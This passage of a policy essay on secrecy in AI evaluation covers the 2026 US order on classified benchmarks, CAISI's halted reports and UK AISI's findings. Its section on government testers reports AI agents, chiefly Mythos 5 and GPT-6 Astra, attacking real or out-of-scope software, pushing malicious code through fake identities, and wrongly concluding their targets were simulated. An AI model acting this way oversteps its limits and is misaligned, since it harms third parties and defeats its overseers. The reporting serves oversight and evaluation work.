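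Need-to-know rules caused another problem during the war. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material dangerously because nobody had told them what it was for or how it could start a chain reaction. Visitors from Los Alamos spotted the danger, and Feynman persuaded the Army to let the plant's staff learn the physics. People inside the project found this fault, but only after someone crossed a boundary between its parts. An AI project that kept its hacking experts and its alignment researchers apart would also need people who could move between the groups.

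In 1970, people who had spent their careers on military research reached a broader conclusion about secrecy. They served on a task force set up to study it by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the task force, and Teller was a member (Federation of American Scientists, *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*). When Seitz submitted the report, he called for "major surgery" on the Defense Department's security system (Defense Science Board, 1970).

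The task force thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%, by classifying less and for a shorter time. It even suggested that the United States might gain more than it lost from unilateral, complete openness, though it considered this impractical at the time. This is unusually good evidence because the members knew the benefits of secrecy firsthand. But they were considering military technology in general, and might not have wanted to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model. A project could protect its weights and still follow their main advice by releasing most of its safety research.

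### What comes out later, and how late

Secrets do become public, and the delay depends heavily on how.

| Secret | How the public learned | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout on a Japanese fishing crew, March 1954 | The crew returned to port ill and a newspaper reported it | 15 days |
| Surveillance inside the United States, from 2001 | Officials talked to the New York Times | 4 years |
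| The AEC's full report on the plutonium injections, 1950 | A scientist pressed for its release | 21 years |
| A memo warning the AEC about its human experiments, 1950 | Reporters and investigators circulated a copy | 43 years |
| The AEC's memo on public opinion and lawsuits, 1947 | A presidential committee released it | 47 years |

These are only the secrets that came out, so the typical delay may be longer. Victims were quickest, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. But unlike the fishing crew, someone harmed by a hidden fault in an AI system might not recognise that anything had happened to them.

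Leaks are faster than official release, but they give outsiders only a partial picture. Under the 2009 order, publishing a secret doesn't automatically declassify it, so officials may be unable to confirm or correct what a newspaper has printed. Official denials can also mislead without anyone lying. An AEC official denied in 1950 that the agency conducted human experiments, but one of the investigators who found the denial suggested that he might not have known about the experiments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation*.

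Foreign spies may learn of a fault years before the public does. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before most Americans heard that the project existed. A rival that learned of a weakness in an American AI system from a stolen report would have a strong reason to keep quiet and exploit it.

Declassified documents can still go unnoticed. The 1950 memo in the table compared the AEC's experiments with those in a Nazi concentration camp. The government declassified it in the early 1970s, but only a handful of researchers knew of it until late 1993, according to Deseret News' *1950 memo said N-experiments were Nazi-like* (1993). The Clinton administration accepted in its response to the advisory committee, published by the Department of Energy, that the rules had kept documents secret for many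 years longer than necessary.

A president can also speed up declassification. In July 2026 Trump said his acting intelligence chief could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official feared that this could expose hacking tools and endanger lives. Officials with that much freedom could also release whatever made their own project look good and keep its faults classified.

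Without such a decision, even the standard ten-year term is very long for AI. If an official had classified a report on an AI system in December 2016, the report would be due for release in December 2026. The system it described would be older than the first GPT model, which OpenAI released in 2018.

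## How US government testing of AI models became less public in 2026

During 2026 the US government made part of its testing of AI models secret and told its civilian testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing assessments. Private companies still built the models and sold most of them to the public, so anyone with an account could still look for faults. The new secrecy covered only the government's tests and the rules for them, and a classified project would hide far more, but this is the closest recent case of American officials withholding the kind of findings about frontier AI that they used to share.

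### What CAISI did before June

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in President Trump's second term. It had deeper access than most outside testers. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, CAISI said on May 5, 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public couldn't yet use. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards.

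CAISI could also publish its findings. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes it as the main government body that tested models before release and informed the public about their capabilities and relative performance. Developers have an interest in how their own models compare with others, so comparisons from a body that sold no models were useful. CAISI also published its analysis of the late-2025 contest over AI agents.

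Even then, the public saw only part of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. The agreements the centre announced in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI allowed testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It is therefore unclear how many of the 40 evaluations the centre would ever have published.

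### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its section on AI models, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable models before release. The review has four steps:

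1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability exceeds a threshold based on the classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computers, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
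4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. One purpose of their early access is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. The order also states that the section doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part.

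The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or deceived its users.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the scheme. It gave CAISI no role by name, but told all three to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that the NSA's director has authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it.

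The NSA also wants the models for its own use. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it was seeking "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). An agency that hopes to use a model's hacking skills has good reason to study them closely, but less reason than a civilian testing centre to tell others about them.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

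A week after the order, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order's text did not require the halt.

The White House had already made the centre take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal hid little because news organisations had reported the announcement.

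The people who spoke to the Journal saw a struggle over who would control testing. According to Hindustan Times, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power, and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI has its own interest in the outcome, since a developer may prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could delay its products.

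The White House neither confirmed nor explained the halt. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and praised Cairncross's work. The first account relied on unnamed sources, but later events support it. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on November 8 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the halt, which officials had linked to carrying out the order, had lasted five months.

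The instruction, as the Journal reported it, covered assessments of models, so CAISI may still have been free to issue guidance and other material. CAISI also kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. The government may therefore have known as much about the models as before. If CAISI found a serious fault that summer, it could still tell the developer. But independent researchers could not have repeated the test, and customers would have had to trust the developer to fix the fault.

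### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

On August 4 officials briefed a handful of invited companies and told them the government would not publish the document. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not join the framework because they knew too little about it. Officials also told the invited companies they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

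Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several offices would take part in reviews. These are sensible precautions against theft. The government could disclose that such rules exist without helping a thief, as long as it kept the exact location and defences of those environments secret.

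Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but doesn't specify that the framework is classified. The reasons for keeping the test questions secret therefore don't automatically apply to the rules of the review.

In August the White House also told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models. Outsiders can already examine these more thoroughly than any others, so the public loses little when the government says nothing about them. But open-weight models will get no government review under the scheme, even though nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

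Kosiba didn't say which companies were taking part when he spoke at an event in Maryland on August 27, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He also didn't confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model or that the scheme was fully in operation. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

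### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued Cairncross's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group wanted a court to order the release of the unclassified material by September 30.

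The two sides instead filed a joint report with the court on September 15. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse linked to the scheme;
- documents naming the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

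On October 30, Cairncross's office replied for all four defendants that they had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. The office supplied an index briefly describing each record.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
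| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government may not have broken a promise when it refused to release the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as coming despite the September agreement, but the changes that Bot Mutiny describes only narrowed the group's request, which isn't the same as a promise to hand the records over.

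The index disclosed more than Kosiba had in August. It describes the 28 messages as identifying partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. If that description is accurate, the government had designated at least one model as covered. The earliest message predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials seem to have been choosing who got early access before they had finished the rules.

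The national security ground applies only to information that officials have properly classified. In the letter, officials claimed disclosure "could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Yet when the suit began, a White House spokesperson had defended the secrecy by saying officials wouldn't broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The spokesperson may have meant other material. Officials may also have classified the framework only after the request, which the rules allow under certain conditions, but the dates in the index don't show whether they did.

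Officials also claimed they couldn't reasonably separate out any passage for release, which is a strong claim because the executive order had already made the document's main subjects public. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

The public also still lacks a specific account of the legal basis. The signed order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The government identified the draft order as the record covering the question, but withheld it as privileged.

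### Who runs the centre

CAISI had little power to resist these changes. In April the White House had asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. According to AP, the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in as director in November. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

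Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

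AP gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear whether they describe the same arrangement. If the October report is right, Cairncross helped to stop the centre's publications, was about to supervise some of its senior staff, and led the office that withheld the framework.

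AP also reported an argument for the change, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. The halt to publication makes this fear hard to test, because outsiders have no new assessments to compare with their own results.

Security officials were meanwhile gaining more control of AI policy. The Director of National Intelligence became head of the Super Intelligence Force in October. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies that met officials on December 3 agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire auditors (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). The teams and auditors would both work for the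 companies, so they wouldn't replace published tests by a government body.

### Reasons for the secrecy, and objections

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark itself. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions.

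Officials said they withheld the trusted partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. There is also a security reason to withhold them, since thieves could use a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose targets.

Semafor's *View* defends the scheme more generally, suggesting that it mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do, which could help with both attack and defence and would be worth keeping private. It also suggests that officials probably aren't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. But immature tests most need outside criticism. The *View* concedes that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence.

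Hickok's main complaint is that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no oversight role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Academics and journalists can't tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

Some critics worry more about government power than about missed faults. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the order's text, which rules out compulsory approval. But ten days after signing the order, the government used a separate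 directive to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so a developer could reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined the voluntary review.

The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit, accepts that national security requires some secrecy. It proposed five questions that the government should still answer in public. The order and the index of withheld records answer them only in part:

| Question | What the public could find out by November 2026 |
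|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Its hacking ability must exceed a secret threshold, and the NSA's director decides. |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | The government gets up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order has no rule for a review that runs late. |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | The government and the developer choose together. The government has published neither the criteria nor the names. |
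| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | The order provides no appeal, though developers can decline to take part. |
| What will the public learn, and when? | The order doesn't require any public report. |

The government could answer the questions about deadlines and appeals without revealing how it tests a model's hacking skills. Developers would then know what they were agreeing to, and outsiders could begin to check whether officials treated competing companies alike.

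## Whether cleared evaluators could replace public access

CAISI kept testing models after officials stopped it from publishing, so secrecy doesn't have to end testing. A classified project could employ cleared evaluators, who have passed government vetting and may see classified material but not publish it freely. Small government teams have already found faults that ordinary users could not have found, which is the best reason to think that cleared evaluators could do much of the testing that the public does now.

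### What government testers have found

In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The most serious attempts failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

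Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, but this is only mildly reassuring. If they misbehaved in 5% of runs on average, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

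An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test, because UK AISI had switched off the filters that developers put on released products. But the team wasn't looking for this behaviour, and nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. The actions began on July 25, and the institute's security staff didn't notice until July 28, when they spotted unusual traffic through general monitoring. They then stopped every run within an hour. People outside the institute also helped limit the damage. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

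UK AISI then investigated why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

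Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in a scenario based on the episode, this time simulating everything so that no real system was at risk. Astra attacked software outside the test's scope and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally did so after the testers rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope. It may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so the rates don't predict what it would do on a real network. The results were still a specific warning about a model the public couldn't yet test.

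Such a team can also build tests that few outsiders could afford. For a test published on December 1, 2026, UK AISI built a well-defended imitation of a company network with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately include a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended.

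Government testers had also found faults in released products. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Together, the weaknesses could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A skilled outsider with an account might have found some of these faults, but the institutes found them and OpenAI responded without waiting for a public complaint.

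Some tests require classified knowledge. Nuclear physics is taught at universities, but the facts that would most help a bomb-maker are secret by law, so an uncleared academic can't reliably judge which of a model's answers are dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter had distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. A classified AI project could use cleared experts at least as easily as Anthropic did.

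### Why the British record is not a test of secrecy

UK AISI publishes a lot, and it tests models built by private companies. Its successes therefore don't show what an evaluator that could not publish would achieve inside a state project.

UK AISI's published work draws on other people's disclosures. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the incidents behind the Astra test. UK AISI had disclosed one of them, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed others, and Reuters had reported one at Meta. A cleared team could read public reports like these, but there would be fewer of them if most frontier development moved into classified projects. According to Help Net Security, the institute also concedes that detecting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown is an unsolved technical problem.

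Others can also check UK AISI's work. Anthropic separately reran the July incident from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Kumari calls this a joint review, but Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the fault, so its confirmation is fairly strong evidence that UK AISI had found a real problem.

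Critics can use the findings as well. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* contrasts UK AISI's results with OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that Astra never followed bad instructions left by other agents on a message board, while Sol followed them 52% of the time. In more realistic work settings, the improvement was only two- or threefold. The post argues that OpenAI had trained away known failures without removing their cause, and cites the simulated attacks as support. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the tests measured different things. But OpenAI's customers could read both sets of results and ask the company about them, whereas they would have seen only the improvement if the British results had been classified.

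### What money and permission buy

Comparing the British and American institutes gives some idea of what a testing team needs. The American figures below come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the post count comes from UK AISI's blog.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Under a third of UK AISI's |
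| Faults credited in the reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Several | None |
| Publication in 2026 | About 40 blog posts from February to October | Officials stopped its model assessments in June |

AP puts funding at $10 million for CAISI and eight times as much for UK AISI. These figures exclude the loan but imply a similar British total, between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, and it also has many more employees. Some of the 40 posts announce partnerships or new software rather than test results.

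The missing credits don't prove that CAISI found nothing in 2026. OpenAI credited it the year before, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI may have reported faults privately, or it may have had too few people to find many. Outsiders can't tell which, and they would have the same trouble judging a cleared team.

CAISI also lacked influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, yet its evaluation apparently mattered little to the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a state project could block a training run, so it would address this problem better than a bigger testing budget would.

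During the halt, in July, UK AISI still published one joint assessment with CAISI, on the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Officials may have been less concerned about reports on a foreign competitor. Still, an ally with its own right to publish can sometimes release findings when an American agency has stopped doing so.

### Who could get a clearance, and how soon

The United States ordinarily gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and American AI research depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Where people studied doesn't establish their citizenship, and some who came from abroad will have become Americans since. But the figures fit a senior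 researcher's estimate, given to the Harrises, that well over half of the researchers at leading AI companies were born abroad.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred experienced testers. If there are 300, half are American citizens, and half of those would accept lifelong limits on what they may publish, a project could recruit at most 75, and fewer if it rejected any of them. These fractions are guesses, but each restriction shrinks the pool left by the previous one.

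The British staff of UK AISI, the institute with the best public record, would count among the "foreign nationals" whom the June order barred from Mythos 5. An American state project could exempt allies. The United States and Britain have shared even nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958. But a similar agreement would probably limit what the British could publish, and it wouldn't help a researcher in India or Brazil.

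Clearances are also slow. The average wait for a new Top Secret clearance was around eight months in 2024 and early 2025, according to government figures. If the wait is still similar, a specialist who applied in June 2026, when METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, would be cleared in about February 2027. By then she would have missed the chance to test GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while they were current.

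A project that planned ahead could keep a pool of cleared people, and officials can sometimes grant temporary access while a background investigation continues. These options work for skills the project knows it needs. When ChatGPT began feeding people's delusions, the useful outsiders included psychiatrists, whom nobody a year earlier would have thought to clear for a frontier AI project.

### Rare faults and faults nobody expects

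Cleared teams could partly make up for their small numbers by running many automated tests. UK AISI tested one AI model in an environment simulated by another, and a state project could simulate thousands of users in the same way.

The cost of finding rare faults depends on what the evaluators are testing. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168. At that price, the 300,000 runs needed to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault would cost about $50 million, more than half of UK AISI's annual funding. Short conversations cost far less, so a well-funded team could easily run more of them than it could read. It would then depend on software to recognise the rare bad one, and the software would look for the kinds of fault its designers had thought of.

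Government testers can study consumer faults when someone asks them to. In 2026, UK AISI published work on how the wording of a question affects sycophancy and on whether chatbots admit to being AI. But these testers don't get complaints from the public about problems nobody had thought to test for. The project's own staff and users could supply some complaints, as Anthropic's employees did with early versions of Mythos Preview, but they would be a less varied group than the public.

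Sponsors also influence what testers look for. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values, towards security threats like cyberattacks. A cleared team assigned to measure a model's hacking ability might do that well but never test for sycophancy.

### Publishing, repeating and judging independently

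A finding can reach the people in charge quickly without being made public. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal for a state project includes a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI abilities, and a dissent procedure that must settle complaints rather than just record them. A representative would speak for dissenters so that they could stay anonymous.

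These channels should work well when leaders want to know about a fault. They help less when leaders already know and choose to proceed, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A cleared evaluator in that position could go to an inspector general or Congress, but couldn't show the public what she had seen.

Publication also exposes testers' mistakes. Readers know about the router error in the December test because UK AISI disclosed it, and they can discount the result accordingly. The institute also admitted that in some of the July runs the instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Cleared evaluators can record such errors just as honestly, but only people with clearance and a need-to-know could check, and some of them would have helped to design the test.

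A state project could ask two cleared teams to repeat each other's work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that replication requires lasting access to the same version of a model, and companies often replace versions. A government could keep every version, so on this point cleared teams might do better than outsiders do now. But the two teams would still share an employer, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that keeping them apart would make their mistakes independent. They would also lack rival companies' motive to expose each other's faults, and might prefer not to embarrass each other.

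The current American scheme already raises doubts about independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that because the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, nobody outside can catch an error. This slightly overstates the director's freedom. According to the think tank IAPS, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department also have a say in the standard, though they and the director all answer to the same president. In a classified project the government would also be the developer, so its testers would be evaluating their own employer's work.

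A tester can work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and according to Transformer its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It still published an account of its own security failure in July. The British government lets the institute publish and has no frontier model of its own to protect, which probably matters more than where the institute's staff used to work.

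### Ways to widen the group

The Federation's proposal, which Mingyan Liu wrote in October 2026, would use federally funded research and development centres as assessors between the developers and the agencies, which would keep the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

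This would remove the conflict of interest that METR and Apollo face because they need a company's goodwill to be invited back. It would do less to reduce dependence on the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. But one of the four centres the proposal names, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mostly for the NSA, and an assessor would hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's standard was wrong.

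A civilian sponsor might help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department that could measure and evaluate models and recruit from the same talent pool as industry. Many people in that pool aren't citizens, so the centre could draw on them fully only if much of its work stayed unclassified.

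Clearing large numbers of academics is more practical than it sounds. About four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in recent years, so the ten thousand researchers Kokotajlo wants to admit would add about a quarter of one per cent. The government has also taken technical advice since 1960 from JASON, a group made up mostly of university scientists with clearances, though it has only a few dozen members at a time.

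The main objection to wider access is the risk of leaks. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something serious in a year, a group of 30 would have about a 3% chance of a leak that year, while a group of 10,000 would have an average of ten leaks a year. A project could reduce the damage by giving most researchers only monitored black-box access and reserving the weights and training methods for a few. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists further precautions that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically and reading rooms where visitors are escorted.

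Need-to-know rules could keep cleared evaluators from following hunches beyond their assigned tasks, even if there were ten thousand of them. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment only because they asked questions unrelated to the original task. A cleared group would gain more from permission to ask such questions than from another thousand members with fixed assignments.

Published summaries would give outsiders some information to work with. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), revealed that every system tested could still be bypassed, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The public learned about both the progress and the remaining weakness without being shown how to carry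 out an attack. A classified project could similarly publish how many serious faults its testers had reported, how many it had fixed and how long the repairs took.

The project would choose which figures to publish. If it announced that it had fixed 38 of 40 serious faults, nobody outside could tell whether testers had reported 400 and officials had reclassified most of them as minor. Deciding in advance which figures to publish would make it harder to hide faults this way, and an inspector general could confirm that the summary matched the secret records. Better still, the government could let a few outside experts examine the material and publish their own conclusions, as it did in 1993 with Skipjack, a secret cipher.

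The table assumes a well-funded cleared team with deep access, no right to publish, and none of these additions.

| What outsiders do now | Could a cleared team do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangers that require secret knowledge | Yes, and better | Most outsiders lack the knowledge. |
| Examine unreleased models, reasoning and training records | Yes, and usually better | Outsiders rarely get this access. |
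| Attack safeguards | Partly | The team can hire skilled attackers but will miss some unusual ones. |
| Repeat earlier tests | Partly | It can keep old versions, but the people repeating the test share an employer. |
| Compare rival developers' models | Partly | It can test public models, but a merged project leaves fewer to compare. |
| Make unexpected scientific discoveries | Partly | It has better tools but fewer people and less freedom to follow a hunch. |
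| Notice rare faults in ordinary use | Partly | Simulated users cover only situations that someone has imagined. |
| Draw on researchers from around the world | Mostly not | Citizenship rules exclude them unless an agreement with an ally covers them. |
| Put public pressure on leaders who ignore a fault | No | The team can complain only through official channels. |
| Let the public check official claims | No | The evidence stays secret. |

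## Secret and open cryptography: DES and public-key encryption

Governments have kept cryptography secret for far longer than they have tested AI models. Since the 1970s academics have worked in public on some of the same problems, so we can compare what each side found and when. Researchers working in secret made two important discoveries years before academics did. But outsiders proved that the American government's standard cipher was weaker than officials admitted, and one of the secret discoveries became useful mainly after academics rediscovered it.

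A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret number that controls the scrambling and lets the intended reader reverse it. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to read messages without the key. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but it may need years to replace a whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should not depend on keeping a design secret, though they don't have to publish it.

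### A public cipher with secret reasons

In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM to protect the messages that its cash machines sent. IBM formed a team to develop a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a US government agency, wanted a single cipher for all unclassified government data. After consulting the NSA, it chose IBM's cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

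A declassified internal NSA history explains why the agency helped. It had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the phone calls of American officials and defence companies, which was a reason to improve civilian security. But foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists might also start using a good public cipher, and the agency wanted to read their messages. It considered whether a standard could be weak enough for a very expensive brute-force attack, which means trying every possible key, but resist every other kind of attack. It worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against those other attacks. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits (binary digits) to 48, and they compromised on 56.

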